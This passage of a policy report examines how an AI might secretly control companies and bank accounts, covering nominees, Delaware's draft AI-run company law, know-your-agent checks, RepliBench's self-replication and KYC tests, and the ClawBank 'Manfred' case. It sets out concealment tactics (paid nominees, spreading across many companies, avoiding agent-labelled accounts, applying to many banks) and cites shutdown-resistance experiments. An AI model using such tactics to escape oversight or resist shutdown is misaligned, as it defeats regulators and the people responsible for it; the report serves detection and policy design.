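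The argument about deterrence depends less on the AI's character. Knobel sees no penalty that would deter an AI agent, because neither the chance of being caught nor the harshness of the punishment matters to it. LoPucki thinks nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but that it may be possible to deter it from particular means of reaching them.

LoPucki's distinction matters for fines. Suppose an AI seeks profit and considers a fraud that would bring in £10,000, with a £50,000 fine if the authorities find out. The fraud is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is 10%, which makes the expected fine £5,000, but not if it is 30%, which makes the expected fine £15,000. An AI that made this calculation would respond to fines, frozen accounts and seized assets much as a company does. Knobel is right about prison, but he goes too far if he means that no financial penalty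 could work. Such penalties stop deterring the AI once the company has nothing left to seize, or if the AI has copied itself into other companies and can carry on without this one.

The lack of deterrence also weakens the registers, which depend on people reporting truthfully about themselves, mainly to avoid the penalty for lying. If an AI hides behind a nominee, only the nominee risks prosecution, whereas a human owner would risk it too. The threat of prosecution can still deter the people who sign the forms, which may be enough if they understand what they are signing.

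If LoPucki is right that AI-controlled companies would appear first in crime, the earliest hidden AI controllers would be the easiest to find, because money laundering can lead a bank to file a report no matter who runs the company. The bank might then close the account without learning that an AI was involved.

### Where an AI is worse or better placed than a human

Parity treats an AI as if it were one more secretive owner. In several respects it is not.

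| | Hidden human owner | Hidden AI controller | Who is better placed to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Can own, sign and sue | Can do none of these in its own name | Human |
| Physical acts | Can do some in person | Relies on others for all of them | Human |
| Family and friends | Can serve as loyal nominees, but also give investigators a lead | None | Unclear |
| Lifestyle | Houses, cars and travel may exceed declared income | None | AI |
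| Number of companies | Limited by time and attention | Can run copies of itself | AI, until someone links the companies |
| Prison | A real threat | No threat | AI |

Controlling a company would make up for much of an AI's lack of legal standing, which looks like its most serious handicap. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and even courts for their own purposes despite having no legal personhood. An AI that controlled a company could have the company sue a supplier, for example. But if the nominee stole the company, the AI would lose the only legal person it could act through. A hidden human owner could in theory sue the nominee, though this would reveal who owned the company. In practice, both the AI and the human depend on keeping the nominee content or afraid, and the human has more ways to do that.

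An AI's reliance on others for physical acts is harder to get around. A hidden human owner can collect a parcel, inspect a warehouse or meet a director in person. An AI has to hire somebody for each of these tasks, and everyone it hires learns something. LoPucki cites investigators' reports that front men usually confess when the police confront them. A front man who worked for a relative can name him, but one who mistook an AI for a human client might confess everything he knew without identifying the controller. He would expose the arrangement but could give the police only a false name and a record of messages.

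An AI has no former wife or indiscreet son who could lead investigators to it. But LoPucki notes that nominees obey out of loyalty, fear or mutual benefit, and an AI has no relatives to serve as loyal nominees. It would probably have to pay its nominees, who might betray it if a rival offered more money or the police offered leniency.

An AI has a clearer advantage in having no personal expenses. Human owners usually hide a company to enjoy its earnings, so at some point money has to reach them. It may pay for a villa or a child's school fees, and someone can compare that spending with the income they declare. An AI could leave its profits in the company or spend them on computing. Computing payments can also be traced, but they lead to a supplier and look like an ordinary business expense.

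Running many companies at once would help an AI to survive. LoPucki imagines an AI with a company in each of ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. On average, the AI would survive in one of them. If the decisions are independent, its chance of surviving somewhere is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Governments copy each other, so the chance would be lower. Companies run by the same software might also behave alike, so a bank or registrar that noticed one might recognise the others. A human with ten companies has less reach but may run them less uniformly.

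Some of these differences can be tested now. Trials with AI agents can show whether they still need a real person to obtain a company and an account, and how much the lack of legal standing hinders them. Past cases of hidden human ownership can show how often the checks worked and whether nominees, relatives or purchases gave the owners away. An AI would be much harder to detect than those owners if most were caught through their spending, but about as easy to detect, or easier, if nominees gave most of them away. Bank data can show whether an AI-run company's payments stand out. The absence of deterrence is the hardest difference to measure, because past cases involve only controllers who could go to prison.

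## The case for identifying AI agents and giving AI-run companies a legal form

Supporters of the third view think the real gap is that a founder has nowhere to declare that an AI runs the company. They argue that looking for a human behind every company is the wrong test once software makes the decisions, because correctly naming a human can still leave the decision-maker unidentified. They want AI agents to have their own identities, or the law to offer a type of company that an AI may openly run.

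### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, March 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, sets out the fullest version of this view. It begins with an imagined accident. In 2030, somebody lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems had used a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody claims the agent named in the logs, and some of the software involved no longer exists. Investigators can't tell which AI did it, or even how many were involved.

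Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, the person it acts for, and they compare it to KYC checks. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another by picking out a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that behaved badly. They use "goal" only to describe behaviour and take no position on whether an AI wants or fears anything.

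They think thin identity is not enough because the human principal may be abroad, dead or insolvent. Even a careful and solvent owner cannot watch every decision, since people use agents to avoid having to do so. They ask the reader to imagine a law under which, if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, only Walmart could be held liable and not the employee.

Thick identity would also help with hidden AI controllers, because it would show whether ten companies had ten controllers or one. But it has to follow the agents' goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and pass her the money before a court can seize it. In the second case, the law would have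 to treat the twins as a single agent.

Copies of an AI may resemble the second pair. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, on whether models resist being shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat a copy's survival as their own.

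### How an A-corp would work

The proposed legal form is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record. Many American states require less of LLCs, and FinCEN has exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners since March 2025.

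An AI would run the A-corp with a cryptographic key, a secret code that produces signatures nobody else can forge. The AI that holds the master key could issue limited permissions to others, for example allowing one copy to read the network settings and another to spend up to $100. A national registry would hold the matching public keys, so a bank or supplier could check a signature in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in much the same way.

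Investigators could also use the signatures to trace an action back through the chain of permissions to the A-corp and then to its owners. The A-corp could not escape responsibility by blaming a rogue copy, because the law would treat every action with a valid signature as the A-corp's own.

Owners would normally have limited liability, though courts could still hold them liable if they underfunded the company or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that a supplier need not learn the owner's name in an ordinary sale, just as a shop sees that a card is valid while the bank knows who holds it. This is hard to reconcile with a public record of ownership, and legislators would have to choose between them.

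The signature would prove that the A-corp acted, but not that its registered owner is the real one, since a nominee can own an A-corp as easily as any other company. The A-corp's advantage over an ordinary company is that everyone would know an AI runs it, so a bank or investigator would know to ask what the owner actually controls.

### How the agents are meant to sort themselves

Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp's property to determine, in three steps, where one AI agent ends and another begins, so officials would not have to work this out.

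Every AI agent needs resources whatever its goal, in particular the processing power it runs on. If the A-corp holds the money that pays for this processing power, a court that takes the money also makes the agent's goal harder to reach.

This gives the AI with the master key a reason to be careful. Suppose one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key and shares it freely, the other copy may spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy would do better to start the other on a limited task, such as researching taxis to the airport, and extend its permissions only as it proves reliable. It should therefore give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals.

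Some key-holders will misjudge this. Agents with conflicting goals will drain their A-corp's funds until it can no longer buy compute. The A-corps that survive this selection will be those whose agents work towards the same ends, so each name in the registry should come to represent one coherent agent.

The argument is based on the economics of ordinary firms, and nobody has tested it with A-corps. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation supports their claim that penalties can influence AI agents, but not that agents would sort themselves into separate companies.

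The mechanism gives AIs a reason to keep rivals out of an A-corp, but it does not push all the AIs that share a goal into the same one. Copies of one model could run ten A-corps, let one take the losses and keep the gains in the other nine. Arbel and colleagues reply that the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage this. That is plausible for an AI running a warehouse, but less so for one that wants extra companies precisely so that it can let one fail. The registry would then show ten agents where there was really one.

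### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may be the first American state to try something similar. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage for a single owner. AICs could exist only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial that can exempt participants from particular state rules.

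The founding document of an AIC would have to state that an AI agent manages the company, and the company's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. This would give founders an official place to declare an AI, which existing forms lack. But the founding document would be allowed to contain only a short list of items, and the identity of the AI system is not on the list. A summary of the AI's structure, abilities and training would go into the operating agreement, which the company would not have to file.

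Applicants for admission must describe the risks to the public, explain how they would test the business and wind it down, and list the rules they want to be exempt from. They must also swear that they are technically able to terminate the AI agent. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would normally decide within 30 days, and applicants could not appeal.

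**Capital.** An AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would need at least that amount in cash or similar holdings. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with liabilities of $400,000 would need assets of more than $500,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or similar holdings. The owner would have to make up any shortfall, and creditors could enforce that duty. In return, the owner of a properly funded AIC would not be liable for its actions merely because the company had acted as the owner's agent or instrument. This protection would not cover fraud, wilful violations of law, or business that the owner should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

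**Activity logs.** The AI would have to keep a signed record of every action it takes. The owner would have to keep the company's records for at least two years after the trial and show them to the state on request. Such logs would be much better evidence of who made a decision than anything a bank sees now. However, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) highlights an exemption that would prevent the public from reading what participants submit. Officials could share the material with other agencies and foreign regulators, but the draft does not mention banks.

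Before dealing with any counterparty, an AIC would have to give its owner's name and registration number, explain the limits on liability, and state when the trial ends and where to complain. It would also have to make clear that Delaware does not endorse it. It would not separately have to disclose that an AI is in charge, so customers would have to infer this from the company's name. The draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals, so read literally it would limit the trial to business customers.

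The Secretary of State or a deputy could suspend a participant immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law, exceeding its approved purpose or harming the state's interests. The participant could appeal to the committee but not to a court.

Banking is the only business the draft rules out. A reporter for the news site Spotlight Delaware asked the main drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He replied "fair enough", but said he did not believe a company would do that in practice.

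Each trial could last up to 24 months and the whole programme 30 months. The act would lapse 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it. An AIC would dissolve if it no longer had an owner, which rules out Bayern's idea of a company without members.

The draft requires much less information about the humans behind an AIC than about the AI. Only organisations formed in Delaware may apply, so every AIC's registered owner would be another company, partnership or trust throughout the trial. Applicants must name a contact person and disclose the criminal convictions of key staff, but the draft does not expressly require them to name their beneficial owners. The committee could add that requirement. Otherwise, Delaware might know that an AI managed a company without knowing who or what controlled the company's owner.

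### Who is promoting the Delaware bill

The public case for the AIC comes from two people closely involved in it. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the programme, chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) state both connections in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail, and that without a legal form the activity would move offshore, onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They also argue that a legal form would give injured parties somebody to sue.

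Delaware has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees on companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state. LoPucki warned that governments competing for such fees would avoid asking companies awkward questions. The AIC only partly fits his warning, because it would face far more questions than an ordinary Delaware LLC. But the state would earn more if many companies adopted the AIC, which could tempt it to relax the conditions once the trial ended.

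According to Quinn, the bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027, and the bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

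### What "know your agent" checks would prove

Payment companies are working on a narrower idea, which they call "know your agent". Gordon (2026) reports in *Know your agent* that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, said in a September speech that financial firms would need to ask who an agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. Two days earlier, a sister company, Ant International, had announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a common framework. The framework is meant to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise trusted agents from each other's systems. The companies will work through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

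The framework is at an early stage, but AI agents can already identify themselves to other software with access tokens. A token is a string of characters that sets out what its holder may do and for how long. The organisation that issues the token vouches for the agent, and anyone who trusts that organisation can accept the token without knowing more about the agent. In payments, the natural issuer would be a bank, wallet provider or card network that had already put the agent's user through KYC checks. The token would then be only as informative about the user as those checks.

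*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of current technical standards. These can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The paper proposes a registry that links every AI system to at least one identified legal person. That would settle who is liable, but a company is also a legal person, so the link might lead only to a shell company (one with no substantial business of its own).

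Suppose an AI secretly controls a company that has a hired human director. The director opens an account, passes the bank's checks and authorises a purchasing agent. Bian's three questions about the agent all have true answers: it is a purchasing agent, it belongs to the company, and the director authorised it. The credential records that a human gave authority to software, but neither it nor the answers show that the director was following an AI's instructions.

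Know-your-agent checks may still help against fraud, since a shop could use them to distinguish a customer's real agent from an impostor. A bank would also learn from them which customers use AI agents. But if agents become common, a company's use of one will be little evidence that an AI controls it. Gordon cites a McKinsey report that agents could handle up to $5 trillion of consumer spending a year by 2030.

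### Why a hidden AI would register

An AI system with a motive to hide has no obvious incentive to register. Arbel and colleagues accept that a voluntary registry would miss agents that lie about who they are. It would also miss dealings in which the other side prefers secrecy, as a money launderer would, or would rather not ask. They therefore want the law to require AI agents that take significant actions in public to register, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

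Delaware's draft has no such duty. A founder could still let an AI run an ordinary LLC, which already offers limited liability without requiring activity logs, capital tests or a name that discloses the AI. The AIC adds exemptions from state rules and firmer protection for the owner. These may appeal to a firm that wants to use AI openly, but they offer little to anyone who wants to conceal it.

Even a compulsory registry relies on people noticing that they are dealing with an AI. A supplier can ask for an agent's credential if the agent presents itself as one, but has no reason to ask if the contracts and emails carry a human director's name. Moving abroad is another way to avoid the registry. Arbel and colleagues hope to prevent this by having large markets and sellers of compute turn away unregistered agents, but those sellers would also have to notice that they were dealing with an AI.

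Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI has less to gain from hiding or going rogue if it can lawfully and openly build up assets and spend them on its goals. This assumes that the AI would get to use the assets, even though humans own the A-corp. In a footnote, they concede that an owner could take all the money as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might instead pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them choose how to spend part of the assets.

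Suppose a registered company earns £100,000 a year and its owner lets the AI use 10%, or £10,000, for its own purposes. A hidden company earns £80,000 after paying its nominees, with a 30% chance of being discovered and losing that year's earnings, so the AI can expect £56,000 from hiding. Registration becomes the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeds 87.5% or the owner lets the AI use more than 56% of the earnings. An AI whose goals match its owner's has nothing to hide, because the whole £100,000 serves those goals. Registration therefore appeals most to the AIs that cause the least concern. Delaware's safeguards strengthen this effect, because an AI whose goals the owner would reject gains little from registering if the owner can retrain or terminate it at any time.

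Another reply is that if honest AI-run companies register, operating without registration becomes suspicious in itself. How much this helps depends on how well a bank or registrar can recognise an AI-run company. If 10,000 out of a million companies were honestly run by AI and another 100 had hidden AI controllers, a perfect test for AI management would pick out 10,100 companies, and about 1% of them would be hidden cases. If 95% of the honest ones registered and investigators set them aside, 600 would remain, and about 17% of those would be hidden cases.

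The improvement mostly disappears if the test makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-run companies, it would add about 9,900 false alarms. Registering the honest companies would then raise the share of hidden cases among flagged companies only from 0.5% to about 1%. Many human-run companies now automate their orders and payments, so the actual error rate may be higher than 1%.

A duty to register would more reliably affect the people involved. A founder who hands all decisions to an AI can currently file truthfully. If the law required the company to register as AI-run, the founder's silence would be an offence that prosecutors could charge even if the company had done nothing else wrong. An employee who knew about the AI would also have a clear violation to report. The duty would achieve less against an AI with no founder, because its hired directors might believe they worked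 for a human client.

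## Whether an AI can open a company and a bank account without a real person

To stay hidden, an AI needs an ordinary company and an ordinary bank account, whatever legal form the law offers to AI-run companies. It could try to pass off an invented person as real, or it could use the identity of a real person who has agreed to it. Only in the second case would investigators have an owner to question about who asked for the account.

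### Tests with an invented person

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, was an early attempt to measure whether an AI could do the first of these. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, wanted to know how close those models were to copying themselves across the internet without human help. To do that, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), install them on other computers, acquire money or compute, and keep its access. The Institute divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks. Its summary gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

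Seven leading models took the tests. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. The scoring was generous, because one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%).

One of the families was a KYC check, which the models failed completely. The check was a simulation, which the Institute calls simple, and it asked for a selfie and an identity document with a matching photograph. The same models handled cryptocurrency payments and cloud providers' websites well, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. The Institute concluded that the models would face significant barriers to traditional finance "without human enablers".

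Better image generators came out after the Institute ran the tests, and it predicted that scores on the KYC task would improve substantially. In other RepliBench tasks, models sometimes failed because they refused to continue after identifying the test as a simulation, or because they skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. The main problem in the KYC task seems to have been a lack of skill, since the Institute describes many of the models' documents as overly simple.

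The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows a steep rise in scores on 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at acquiring compute and money, the part of RepliBench that includes the KYC check. But the report gives no separate result for that check, so it is unclear whether the Institute's prediction came true. The Institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to do so.

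Models have become much more capable since the summer of 2025, so the total failure in the first tests is now weak evidence about what an AI could do. Success in the simulation wouldn't prove much about a real bank either, because a bank can also compare an applicant's details with official or commercial records, where an invented person has no history. The Institute says similarly of RepliBench as a whole that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still fail in practice.

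### What Manfred's company shows

In May 2026 it looked as if an AI had got through the real checks. ClawBank, a project that provides AI agents with companies, bank accounts and crypto wallets, announced on X on 1 May that its agent Manfred had formed a company without any direct instruction to do so. According to JBizNews, it cited a registration for Aineko LLC in Ohio. CoinDesk's report, which TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* summarises, adds that Manfred had obtained a crypto wallet, a bank account with federal deposit insurance, and an employer identification number (EIN), which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to identify a business. (The insurance protects deposits if the bank fails. It is no evidence of whose identity the bank checked.)

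Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told CoinDesk that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation, according to Claw Times. Much of the story depends on claims by Conder and ClawBank, which offers the service Manfred was demonstrating. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats Manfred's independence as an allegation, which seems right.

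Accounts differ on what Conder did himself. According to *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, no human signed the founding documents, made a phone call or typed answers into the IRS website. Rentier Digital also reports that no lawyer was involved and that Conder notarised nothing, but says he signed as the company's legal guarantor. The accounts could both be partly right if Manfred filled in the forms and Conder gave his name and accepted liability.

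The tax rules make it very likely that someone gave the IRS a person's name. Under the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, anyone applying for an employer identification number (EIN), apart from government bodies, must name an individual rather than an entity as the "responsible party". That person must own, control or exercise effective control over the business and directly or indirectly manage its money, and cannot be a nominee. Online applicants give the responsible party's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number, and third parties who apply need a signed authorisation, according to IRS guidance on the form.

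Manfred has no such number, so an application that followed the rules must have contained a human's. Despite its opening claims, BlockEden.xyz similarly reasons later in its post that either ClawBank named Conder or another human, or the form contained statements that the IRS would consider inaccurate. It also reports that the EIN was issued within seconds, which makes it unlikely that an official checked who controlled the company.

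Conder could probably have truthfully named himself on the form. If he owned Aineko and managed its money indirectly, through an agent he had built, he would seem to meet the IRS definition no matter who filled in the form. The form would then be correct but reveal nothing about Manfred.

Ohio also requires signatures to form an LLC. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), "one or more persons" must execute the document that creates the LLC, and the company's statutory agent, who receives legal papers on its behalf, must sign an acceptance. The definitions in the Ohio Revised Code (2021) describe the "organizer" as a person who executes this document. Company statutes usually count companies as persons too, so the organizer could have been Fraction Software LLC, the firm through which Conder built ClawBank, but it could not lawfully have been Manfred.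 The document does not have to name the owners, so even the filing might not show who owns Aineko.

When a company opens an account, US banks must identify its human beneficial owners. BlockEden.xyz points out that Manfred has no passport or driving licence, and that the bank must therefore have accepted a human's document or made an unexplained exception. The federal register of company owners would not help, since domestic companies no longer have to report to it.

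JBizNews notes that, in a manifesto published before the Ohio registration, Manfred claimed to have a bank account. A company cannot be a bank's customer before it exists, so if the claim was true, the account belonged to somebody else, whose identity the bank would have had to verify.

| Claim | What supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Manfred has a company | ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC | Who signed the founding document, and who owns the company |
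| The company has a tax number | ClawBank's account, as reported by CoinDesk | Whose taxpayer number the application contained |
| It has an insured bank account | ClawBank's account, and Manfred's earlier manifesto | Whose name the account is in, and whose identity the bank verified |
| No human directed the process | Statements by ClawBank and Conder | What Conder set up, instructed or signed |

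A later ClawBank project gives some idea of what Conder means by autonomy. In July, Unchained reports, ClawBank and another company announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Conder said it was not a scripted demo and that he had given the agents one goal: "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." The agents chose what to trade and on what terms, but a human had decided that they should trade and had built the tools they used.

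The Manfred case is reasonable evidence that an AI can do the paperwork of founding a company. It is poor evidence that an AI can satisfy a bank without a human, because no published account appears to name the person whose identity the bank verified. The bank's customer file would show who that was. Manfred was also not hidden. Its developer told the press about it, so anyone who wanted to question a human about Aineko could have started with the developer.

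Brian Armstrong said that AI agents cannot open bank accounts, and the Manfred case is weaker evidence against him than it appeared from the headlines. Rentier Digital points out that Manfred had its account 53 days after Armstrong's post. But Armstrong was talking about an agent that has to pass a KYC check itself, and nothing in the record shows that Manfred passed one.

### Accounts that agents use in a customer's name

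Other companies sell a similar service and state plainly whose identity they check. Meow, an American provider of business bank accounts, opened its accounts to AI agents in April 2026. On 28 May, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced that an agent can use Meow to form a company in any US state, open an account for it, issue a card and send the first invoice, all in one conversation with the user.

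Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* calls the identity check the one step that requires a person, "by design, not by limitation". The agent sends a link to the human beneficial owner, who enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. The identity firm Plaid verifies the owner.

Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* describes a second step that a person still performs, a review in which the owner decides what the agent may do with the money. It also states that fully automated company formation by agents "doesn't exist yet". This is hard to reconcile with the May announcement, unless Meow wrote it earlier or means something stricter by "fully automated". Meow still tells customers that they must prove who they are, even though it has good reason to advertise how little they have to do.

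Arvanaghi writes that, by default, agents also cannot move money unilaterally. The customer switches each type of transfer on or off and sets daily and per-transaction limits. Meow records the agent's actions in the same log as a human's. The Miami Herald lists further safeguards, including two-factor authentication and a human approval procedure.

Ant International, the payments company working with Visa and Mastercard on recognising agents, has a comparable product called Account for Agent. It is a business account for merchants that agents can use to move money under set permissions, although the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) suggests that the agents are the customers.

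These are all cases of delegation, in which a known person or business is the customer and has told the provider that software will act for it, much as a company might give its bookkeeper access to the account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, proposes making this a general rule. It points out that current KYC rules assume a human account holder, which leaves it unclear who the customer is when an agent transacts independently. *SoK* proposes that whoever deploys an agent should complete the KYC checks at that moment and have their legal identity tied to the agent's digital one. The platform's operator would monitor payments for crime, and the agent itself would count as an automated process with no regulatory duties.

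This would usefully settle who is responsible for an agent, but the verified customer could later stop supervising it. Meow lets customers set their own limits, so a customer could raise them as far as Meow allows and never look at the log again. That would hand the company over to the AI, and the identity check would have produced the same result.

Meow's marketing also encourages customers to give each agent its own company. One verified person might then own thirty companies, each with its own account and card. Meow could easily see this because the same owner would appear in all thirty files, but the LLCs might look unrelated to an outsider.

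An openly delegated account makes concealment harder if its log separates the agent's actions from the owner's, because an investigator can then see which of them made each payment. An ordinary bank record would not show this. An AI with something to hide would therefore have reason to avoid accounts designed for agents and use a human's ordinary login instead, since the bank would see only what looked like a customer banking online.

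Banks have not settled how much account access to give AI agents. Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Some of the biggest American banks, including JPMorgan, restrict agents' access to personal accounts, while smaller banks are allowing more of it (Yang, *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*). If business accounts follow the same pattern, openly AI-run companies will be concentrated at a few smaller banks and payment firms. These institutions would know the most about such companies and also have the strongest commercial reasons to accept them.

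Agents that move money for their owners are becoming common, and developers are building for this market. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions rather than only read and analyse data. The Institute did not test whether the tools worked as their publishers described.

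### How often invented identities get through

This evidence doesn't show how often an invented person passes a real remote check, because RepliBench measured results in a simulation, and Meow and Ant ask for a real customer. The rate is also inherently hard to measure, since banks and regulators can count only the forgeries they find.

A bank can't count the forged applications it hasn't detected, so it may underestimate the share that get through. Suppose a bank rejects 900 forged applications in a year and later discovers 100 more that it had accepted. It would calculate that 100 out of 1,000 got through, or 10%. If another 400 remain undetected, the true figure is 500 out of 1,400, or about 36%. Detected fraud can also rise because checks have improved, so it is a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. The 12 million appointments that Companies House has verified have a related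 limitation, since the total would include anyone the check had wrongly accepted.

A bank supervisor could get a usable estimate of how often banks accept invented applicants by sending them a known number under controlled conditions and counting the acceptances. It could publish the rate without disclosing the method. Repeating the test with each new generation of AI models would show whether the checks were keeping up. RepliBench could provide only suggestive evidence of that.

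A low error rate would protect banks less against an AI than against a human fraudster, because an AI can easily apply to many banks. If each bank wrongly accepted 1% of invented applicants, an AI that tried 100 banks would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes the attempts are independent, which they might not be. Banks that shared information about rejected applications could recognise later ones, and a burst of similar applications might attract attention.

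The AI would also need a company, so in Britain the same invented person would have to pass identity checks at both Companies House and the bank. If each check accepted 1% of invented applicants, and the two worked independently, only one in 10,000 would pass both. If the checks relied on the same evidence, the second would add much less protection, because whatever deceived one would probably deceive the other.

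### Borrowed identities and in-person checks

Public evidence suggests that an AI today is more likely to get a company and a bank account through a real person's identity than through an invented one. Meow requires a real person's identity, and getting Manfred's tax number almost certainly required one too. No public case appears to show a bank accepting a person invented by an AI.

That evidence is biased, though, because ClawBank and Meow publicise what their agents do to attract customers. An AI that had secretly opened an account in an invented name would have no reason to announce it, and the bank might not know. The lack of known cases could therefore mean that there are none or that a few haven't been found.

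The distinction determines how much the in-person checks that Knobel proposes would achieve. They would be very effective against an invented identity, because a person would have to bring the document in, however good an AI's forgeries became. The AI would need an accomplice, or at least someone to run the errand, as well as a convincing forgery.

In-person checks would change very little if the AI used a borrowed identity. Meow's customer would show a driving licence at a counter instead of photographing it at home, and the agent would then run the account as before. If the bank verified Conder for Manfred's account, he could have gone to a branch in Ohio and got the same result. Unlike a selfie check, a clerk might ask what the company does and who runs it. But an owner who had been open about the AI would have nothing to hide, and one paid to keep quiet could prepare an answer.

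The cost of a compulsory visit would fall mainly on founders abroad, whom Arvanaghi names as one of Meow's audiences. Whether the visit is worth the expense depends on how often invented applicants pass remote checks, and that figure is missing. A visit adds little security if remote checks stop nearly all of them, but it may be the only check that still guarantees a human being is involved at the start if AI-made identities come to pass remote checks regularly.

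An optional visit would not have this effect. British directors can choose a remote check instead, and an AI with an invented director would pick whichever route was easiest. The scheme therefore protects against invented people only as well as its weakest route does.

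## How often the checks find hidden human owners

An AI system that used a real person's identity would hide much as a person does by putting a company in a cousin's name. Evidence about hidden human owners is therefore the nearest thing to a test of how well an AI could hide. Some of it comes from political scientists who posed as customers and counted the firms that asked who they were, and the rest comes from investigators, journalists and courts that exposed particular owners.

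Nobody knows what share of hidden owners the checks find, which would be the most useful figure. The political scientists know how many firms they approached, but they never had to keep an owner hidden for long. The exposed owners stayed hidden, sometimes for years, but nobody knows how many other hidden owners there are.

### What company formation firms asked for

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports the first large test of corporate service providers. They sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Their later book of the same title gives slightly lower totals. They tested providers because they knew of only one company registry, Jersey's, that recorded beneficial owners at the time. If a provider didn't ask for the owner's identity, probably nobody else would have it.

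No official list of providers existed, so the team searched the web country by country. They found 1,785 firms in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. They ran one experiment on an international sample and another on 1,722 of the American firms.

The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their business confidential. In almost all the emails, the consultant asked what identity documents the provider would need. The team wrote 12 versions, varying the consultant's background or what the consultant said about the rules. They assigned the versions to providers at random, so any difference in the replies beyond chance should come from the email and not from the kind of firm that received it.

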